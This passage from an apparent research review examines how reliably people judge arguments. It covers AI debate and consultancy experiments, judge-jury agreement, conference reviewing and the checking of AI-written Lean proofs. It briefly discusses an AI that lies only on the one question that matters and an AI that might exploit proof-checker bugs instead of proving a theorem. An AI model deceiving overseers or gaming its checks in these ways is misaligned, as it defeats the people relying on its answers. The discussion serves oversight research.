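| Questioned a consultant | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The main result is that, among the 92 people who only read a debate, the number who were right rose from 38 to 53. Nineteen of the 54 people who had been wrong switched to the right answer (35%), while 4 of the 38 who had been right switched to the wrong one (11%). If the debates had only made people doubt their answers and guess again, many more of those who started out right would have switched.

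The final accuracy is less impressive than the improvement. Only 92 people judged, and 53 answered correctly, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 68%, which is not clearly better than chance. These judges also happened to start well below 50%. People in the two discussion experiments read the same kind of debate and answered the same kind of question before they talked to anyone, so their answers can be included too. Across all three groups, right answers rose from 157 to 190 out of 324, or from 48% to 59%. The range of uncertainty for the final rate is then about 53% to 64%, which is above chance, but people were still wrong about four times in ten.

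Debate most helped people whose general view of the topic was wrong. Among 45 such people in the main experiment, the number who chose the right statement rose from 9 before the debate to 20 after it, which left more than half still wrong.

Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves accuracy and consultancy does not, but they don't report a direct test of one against the other for human judges. Without that test, the difference between the two could be due to chance, even if accuracy clearly changed in one group and not in the other. Final accuracy was 9 points higher after debate than after consultancy, with a range of uncertainty from about −6 to 24 points. The difference in how much accuracy changed was larger, at 19 points in favour of debate, with a range from about 2 to 36, but part of it exists because the debate group started 10 points lower.

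Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without making them more accurate. Debate raised it less, from 58 to 68.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether people had learned something general about the topic. After the debate about American policy, for example, they might ask people whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. People were right 58% of the time, which is not clearly above chance for a group of 89.

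No specialists checked the statements, so some of the judges' "mistakes" may have been reasonable. In the supersonic example, the debater defending the ban dated it to 1973, three years before Concorde's first commercial flights, so there was not yet much of a market to constrain. The American government had also paid to develop a supersonic airliner until Congress ended the funding in 1971. A judge who knew this history could well have chosen the statement about research. The debater for that side also could not make its best case, because the rules required it to argue throughout that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

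### Voting works better than talking

After the experiment, Carro and colleagues also calculated how small juries would have voted by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. A majority vote gave the right answer in 45 groups (62.5%). Giving more weight to the votes of more confident people gave the right answer in 47 (65.3%), the highest accuracy of any procedure they tried with human judges. The difference of two groups is too small to mean much, and the range of uncertainty for the higher figure is about 54% to 76%.

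This is roughly the result we would expect if three judges were each right 59% of the time and made their mistakes independently. The majority would then be right with a probability of 0.59³ + 3 × 0.59² × 0.41, or about 63%.

People's confidence after the debate also helped indicate whether their answers were right. In the main group and the group that later talked to other people, about 61% of all answers were right, compared with 74% of those given with a confidence of at least 75. An overseer could act on the confident answers and send the remaining questions to someone with more time or knowledge.

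Talking, by contrast, did not clearly improve people's judgments. In one group, 127 people discussed the debate in small online chats for three to ten minutes. Before the discussion 80 of them were right, and afterwards 79 were, though their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Among the 105 people who talked to two AI models, the number who were right rose from 57 to 60, which could easily be due to chance.

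Discussion did help the jurors in the mock trial about PCBs, but they had heard a lawyer explain specific flaws and could remind one another of them. Someone in an online chat who correctly believed that a supercomputer had reached a certain speed had no way to show the others that it was true, so the problem was not, in Laughlin's terms, demonstrable for that group.

The makeup of a panel of AI judges can affect whether its accuracy improves during discussion. Carro and colleagues set up panels of seven AI judges and instructed some of the judges to start from a false belief. Accuracy fell from 51% to 48% during discussion when all seven were copies of one model, but rose from 58% to 64% when the panel contained different models with different invented backgrounds. In the panels of copies, judges in the minority tended to give in to the majority whether or not it was right. The experiment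 changed the models and the backgrounds together, so we can't tell which of them helped.

### When an opponent's help is worth having

Tests with AI judges can also help explain why debate works in some experiments and not in others. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues had weaker AI models judge stronger ones on many kinds of tasks. Carro and colleagues report that when the judges could see everything the debaters saw, they did not consistently do better with debate than when answering alone.

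Elasky and colleagues looked for the conditions under which debate helps. In their version, one AI solves a programming or logic problem and defends its solution. A critic then says whether it agrees, and a weaker AI judges whether the solution is correct. They compared this with open consultancy, which uses the same first AI but no critic.

The critic helped in three of the five pairs of models tested. In those pairs, the judge's score rose by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point scale that weights recognizing right and wrong solutions equally. Most of the gain came from the judge endorsing fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairs, the critic made no clear difference.

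Debate succeeded when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarizing them. For example, if a critic says that a program fails when the input is zero, the judge can work through that case. Where debate failed, the critics were no better than the judges, and the judges did much less checking once a critic had spoken. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, but the explanation fits the human experiments fairly well. Judges of the hidden stories could check a quotation. The debaters on supersonic flight probably knew much more than their readers, but the readers had no way to check what either debater said.

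Elasky and colleagues also found that removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference. One independent criticism gave the judge nearly all the benefit. Recchia and colleagues describe a similar hint from an earlier study, in which the strongest alternative to debate was showing the judge separate arguments for both answers. Perhaps hearing a case for each side matters more than the exchange between them. If so, debates could be shorter, but these experiments have hardly tested the theory's central idea, which is to narrow a dispute step by step until the judge can settle it.

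### Debate against an adviser that picks its own answer

Debate's advantage over consultancy was surprisingly similar in size across the experiments with human judges, except the one with GPT-4, which was weak at both debating and lying.

| Experiment | Who argued | Right after debate | Right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |
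| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 70% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 49% |

All of these experiments assigned the consultant its answer instead of letting it choose one (open consultancy), so they can't show whether debate would give human judges better answers than a leading model's own advice.

The deference baseline suggests that this standard would be hard to meet. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, an AI judge that could read the story chose the right answer 92.5% of the time, so anyone who copied its answers would have done better than the people who judged debates, who were right 88% of the time. The difference is much larger for the unfamiliar topics. Google's Gemini 3 Flash picked the right statement 93% of the time before reading any debate, while people who had read one were right 59% of the time.

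That comparison assumes that the AI is trying to give the right answer, which an overseer may not know. A system could answer a thousand ordinary questions honestly and lie about the one that matters, and a person who always deferred would accept the lie. Experiments with assigned wrong answers show how well people would resist if half the answers were lies, which favours a suspicious judge much more than one lie in a thousand would. A more realistic test would let a leading model choose its own answers, make a small share of them deliberately wrong, and compare people who hear only that model with people who also hear a critic.

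## Records of real verdicts, conference reviews and AI-written proofs

In real trials, conference reviews and checks of new theorems, people do full-length versions of the tasks in these experiments. A trial's evidence can take weeks to present, people on each side badly want to win, and a wrong verdict can put a defendant in prison for years. But researchers usually have no way to check which decision was right. DNA tests have shown some convictions to be wrong, but only where someone had kept suitable evidence and asked for a test, so we can't tell from them how often verdicts in general are wrong. Researchers have mostly had to compare two decisions on the same case.

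### Judges and juries

In the 1950s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked American judges presiding over jury trials how they would have decided without the jury. Their book *The American Jury* (1966) covers about 8,000 criminal and civil cases. Judge and jury agreed in 78% of the criminal trials and 78% of the civil ones, according to *Juries Judging Science* (Hans, 2025). The table gives Kalven and Zeisel's breakdown for criminal trials, counting half of the hung juries as convictions and half as acquittals.

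| | Judge would convict | Judge would acquit |
|---|---|---|
| Jury convicted | 64% | 3% |
| Jury acquitted | 19% | 14% |

Some of this agreement would occur even if judges and juries ignored the evidence, because both usually convict. If judges convicted a random 83% of defendants and juries a random 67%, they would still agree 61% of the time (0.83 × 0.67 + 0.17 × 0.33). They disagreed mostly about acquittals. When a jury convicted, the judge nearly always agreed, but the judge would have convicted in 19 of every 33 cases where the jury acquitted.

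Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues (2005), in *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, found essentially the same rate of agreement almost 50 years later. Both judges and jurors rated the evidence, and by either set of ratings, judges were more likely than juries to convict when the evidence was middling. We would expect this if juries simply require more proof. For example, if a judge convicts when guilt seems at least 80% likely and a jury when it seems at least 90% likely, they will disagree about every defendant in between, even if they read the evidence the same way.

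Another explanation, from Kalven and Zeisel, is that when the evidence is close, jurors may feel free to act on values the law leaves out, such as sympathy for the defendant. Farrell and Givelber (2010) discuss this explanation in *Liberation Reconsidered*. Under either explanation, many of the disagreements are not failures to understand the evidence.

Kalven and Zeisel found that judges and jurors disagreed no more often in difficult cases than in easier ones. They should have disagreed more often if jurors had trouble with difficult evidence and judges did not, so *Decisionmaking About General Damages*, an article about how juries set compensation, treats the finding as a sign that jurors understood the evidence. Eisenberg and colleagues also found little evidence that complexity explained disagreements between judges and jurors.

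This result is reassuring about juries only if judges understand difficult evidence. Judges in Florida were as willing to admit flawed research as sound research, and Hans cites a finding that only about 7% of federal judges had majored in science or technology. A confounded study could mislead both the judge and the jury, and they would then agree. The ratings of complexity would probably not reveal the problem, because a judge who doesn't notice a confound has no reason to call the study difficult, and a fraud trial with 40 witnesses is complicated even if it requires no special knowledge.

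When judge and jury disagree, as they did in 22% of cases, only one of them can be right, so their average accuracy is at most 78% plus half of 22%, or 89%. It would be only 69% if both were wrong in 20 of the 78 cases per hundred where they agreed. If they were equally accurate and made mistakes independently, each would be right about 87% of the time, because 0.874² + 0.126² is about 0.78. But they hear the same witnesses and lawyers, so they probably share many mistakes, and 87% is probably too high.

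These calculations also assume that every case has a right verdict. Hans points out that many don't, since a verdict depends on whom the jury believes as well as on what the science shows. Juries have heard rival experts on whether the weedkiller Roundup causes non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer, and some have decided for the plaintiff and others for the manufacturer. Each plaintiff had a different history, so the verdicts don't necessarily contradict one another. After one plaintiff won, the judge wrote that there was credible evidence on both sides of the scientific question.

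### Two committees for the same paper

NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, tested its own reviewing in 2014 by dividing its reviewers into two committees and sending about a tenth of the submissions to both. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the experiment, reported these decisions on 166 papers:

| | Second committee accepted | Second committee rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 22 | 22 |
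| First committee rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed about 43 papers, or 26%, but the second committee rejected half of the 44 papers that the first accepted. The overall disagreement rate was lower because the committees agreed on many rejections, much as agreement on convictions raises the overall agreement rate in court.

If two committees each accept a share *a* of the papers and disagree about a share *d*, half of the disagreements are papers that only the first committee accepted. The second committee would therefore reject *d*/(2*a*) of the papers the first accepted. Alina Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021, when the conference had more than five times as many submissions. The two committees disagreed about 23% of 882 papers, and each accepted about 23%. Since 0.23/(2 × 0.23) = 0.5, another committee would again have rejected about half of the accepted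 papers.

The committees still did better than a lottery. If they had picked papers at random in 2014, accepting 44 and 43, they would have disagreed about 64 papers instead of 43 and jointly accepted about 11 instead of 22. They also agreed much more about which papers to reject than about which to accept. Cortes and Lawrence later checked how often the papers had been cited. Higher review scores went with more citations among the rejected papers, most of which appeared elsewhere, but scores and citations were not correlated among the accepted papers. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying good ones.

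Conferences also choose papers for novelty and interest, so two committees could agree that a proof is correct but disagree about whether it is interesting enough to accept. The experiments therefore don't show how often reviewers disagree about soundness. A shared rejection also doesn't show that reviewers found the same fault, or a real one. In the BMJ trial, most untrained reviewers recommended rejecting a paper with planted errors, although they typically found only about two of the nine major ones.

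### New proofs that nobody has read

AI systems now prove theorems that no person had managed to prove, so the people who check these proofs are judging arguments they could not have produced. One such proof refutes the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns flat-faced shapes, such as cubes, in any number of dimensions. The conjecture was that the number of edges needed to travel between any two corners of such a shape grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of faces and dimensions. In 2010 the mathematician Gil Kalai led an open online collaboration that did not solve the problem. OpenAI released an AI-written disproof on 24 November 2026.

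Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, accepted the result four days later. He had heard about it from a colleague, Jesús De Loera, whose email led to an exchange among experts and who was planning an online seminar on the new work. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts, who researches the same kind of problem, gave a more explicit reason for believing it. Huiberts had not looked at the proof but saw that it had a certificate from Lean. Nobody could have checked the disproof by examining an example. According to an AI that Huiberts asked, the smallest shape it constructs has 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ dimensions, a number with about ten billion billion digits.

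Lean is a program that checks proofs written in its own formal language. A small part, the kernel, tests whether each step follows from the rules of logic and what the proof has already established. Formal proofs used to be very slow to write. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that people needed about 20 working years to write one for the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to pack spheres. In 2026 Anthropic's AI took 11 days to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean.

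The most extreme example so far is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, made the proof with the company's AI, Claude, and released it on 20 November 2026. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Alpöge published no readable version because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A mathematician reading ten pages a day would need about 100 years of full-time work to read that many.

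The checking took about a day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran it using Claude Code, and all 175,187 files of the proof compiled without errors that afternoon (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Two separately written checkers then accepted the whole proof, nanoda in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads and con-leche in just over three minutes. Dozens of other people also compiled the proof. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that it was correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

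Claude checked a proof that it had helped write. This was less circular than it might seem, because nobody was relying on Claude's opinion of the argument. Claude ran programs that anyone with a large enough computer could run again, and many people did.

Proof checkers can themselves contain mistakes. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a series of bugs that turned up in Lean's kernel and other checkers during 2026, as AI models became very good at finding them. Some people feared that an AI asked for a difficult proof would exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen an AI try this without being told to, but thought that more checkers of the usual kind would not be enough. His own checker, con-leche, comes with a formal proof, which relies on standard set theory, that it cannot accept a proof of a false statement.

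### What the proof checker leaves to people

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), published eight days before the Riemann proof appeared, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard lists four questions to ask about an AI-written Lean proof. Does the formal statement match the theorem people care about? Does the code compile? Does it prove that statement? Could it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel? Software can largely answer the last three, but the first needs a person who understands both the mathematics and Lean's language.

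Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* does not equal *cⁿ*. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake would soon show, because no proof could succeed. A mistake that made the statement trivially true would be more dangerous. If someone mistyped the condition so that *n* had to be both greater than 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify. The statement would then be true whether or not *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* equals *cⁿ*, and Lean would accept a proof of it.

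For the Riemann hypothesis, people had already done this part of the work. The statement was in Mathlib, a large library of formal mathematics, where experts in Lean and number theory had examined it. It is short: if the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of the known exceptions (−2, −4, −6, ...), then the real part of *s* is 1/2. Two programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly this statement. The release also contained a proof of the "generalized" Riemann hypothesis, but according to Sutherland's log, the name here covers only one family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. A reader who knew a broader meaning could have misunderstood what the proof established, and Lean would not have detected the mistake.

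Other statements are much harder for people to check. The AI company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what the theorem says, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the most unusual groups on the list. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that the AI proved it. This evidence is indirect but real, because a wrong entry in the list would probably make the theorem false.

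People can also assume that Lean checked something it did not. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts, fewer than half of them with Lean code. Buzzard counted 290 theorems with code and found that in about 38 cases (13%) the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem from 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not said otherwise, so the mistake would be the reader's if they saw that a paper came with Lean code and assumed the code covered its main theorem.

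Even when the formal theorem is the right one, its proof may differ from the written proof. Torres describes a paper on OpenAI's result about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In it, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written argument. A Lean proof can therefore establish that a theorem is true while the argument people read contains a mistake.

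In December 2026 OpenAI released two proofs that the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is false. The conjecture was that a four-dimensional shape that can be stretched into a sphere can also be matched to one smoothly, without creases. The proof checker Lean has verified one proof. The other uses a method that Kim Morrison helped to develop, so Morrison is about as well placed as anyone to judge it. Yet Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, joked that without a Lean proof "maybe it is nonsense" and invited others to help formalize it.

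The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that such verdicts miss the point of a proof, which should be something people can share and learn from. This is a fair complaint about what mathematicians have gained so far, and the Lean and Mathlib communities also look forward to people explaining the new ideas. But it is no reason to doubt the theorem. The people who accepted the Riemann proof had evaluated a statement and a checking procedure, but not the argument.

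### Looking for a wrong proof that experts accepted

It is hard to find a public record of outside experts accepting an AI's proof of a major open problem and later discovering that it was wrong. The nearest case comes from OpenAI's October release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. None of the three had a Lean proof. OpenAI had published them with a warning, quoted in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Nothing suggests that specialists had read and approved the three papers.

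Three withdrawals out of 722 would be an error rate of 0.4%, but that counts only the errors that came to light. Buzzard still counted three withdrawn papers in mid-November. Either the rest have very few errors or few people had read them closely, and the withdrawals alone don't show which.

In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) used AI to check a few dozen published mathematics papers. It flagged a mistake in five, and he confirmed all five. One was in his own 2023 paper, in a calculation he had been unsure about for some time. He had not found the mistake when he wrote the paper, but he could confirm it once the AI showed him where it was. His test doesn't show how many mistakes the AI missed. He is also an expert in the subject, so a lay judge might not have been able to confirm the flags.

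On the day the Riemann proof appeared, Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which was written without AI. Brian Conrad, another mathematician, had already spent months on it. Within about eight hours, Vakil wrote that readers had reported problems they found using AI models. The case shows how slowly even a specialist reads a long argument, and how quickly others can find possible faults with AI models. It doesn't show an expert accepting a bad proof, because Conrad had not publicly endorsed the draft.

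### Where the records match the experiments

The clearest point of agreement between the mathematical records and the experiments is that people have trouble checking whether an argument establishes what it is said to establish. Beginners reading proofs and experienced reviewers of the migraine paper both missed such mismatches. With AI-written proofs, Lean can do the line-by-line checking that students find hard, but someone still has to check that what was proved matches what is claimed. For several large results, it was unclear whether anyone had finished doing so.

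The records also support the finding that experts can often confirm a flaw once someone points it out, even if they would have struggled to find it themselves. The records provide little evidence about whether jurors can do this, because a judge who agreed with the jury may have missed the same flaws.

In all three settings, some disagreement comes from different standards, so better checking would not remove it. Juries seem to want more proof than judges do, conference committees can value different things in the same paper, and mathematicians split evenly over a short calculus proof whose details they understood.

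OpenAI's unformalized manuscripts could provide the missing means of checking specialists' verdicts. Specialists could read some of them now and record which they accept and where they suspect a mistake, before anyone tries to formalize the arguments in Lean. The formalization would have to follow each written argument step by step. If an AI found a different proof, that would settle the theorem but wouldn't show whether the specialists had judged the original correctly.
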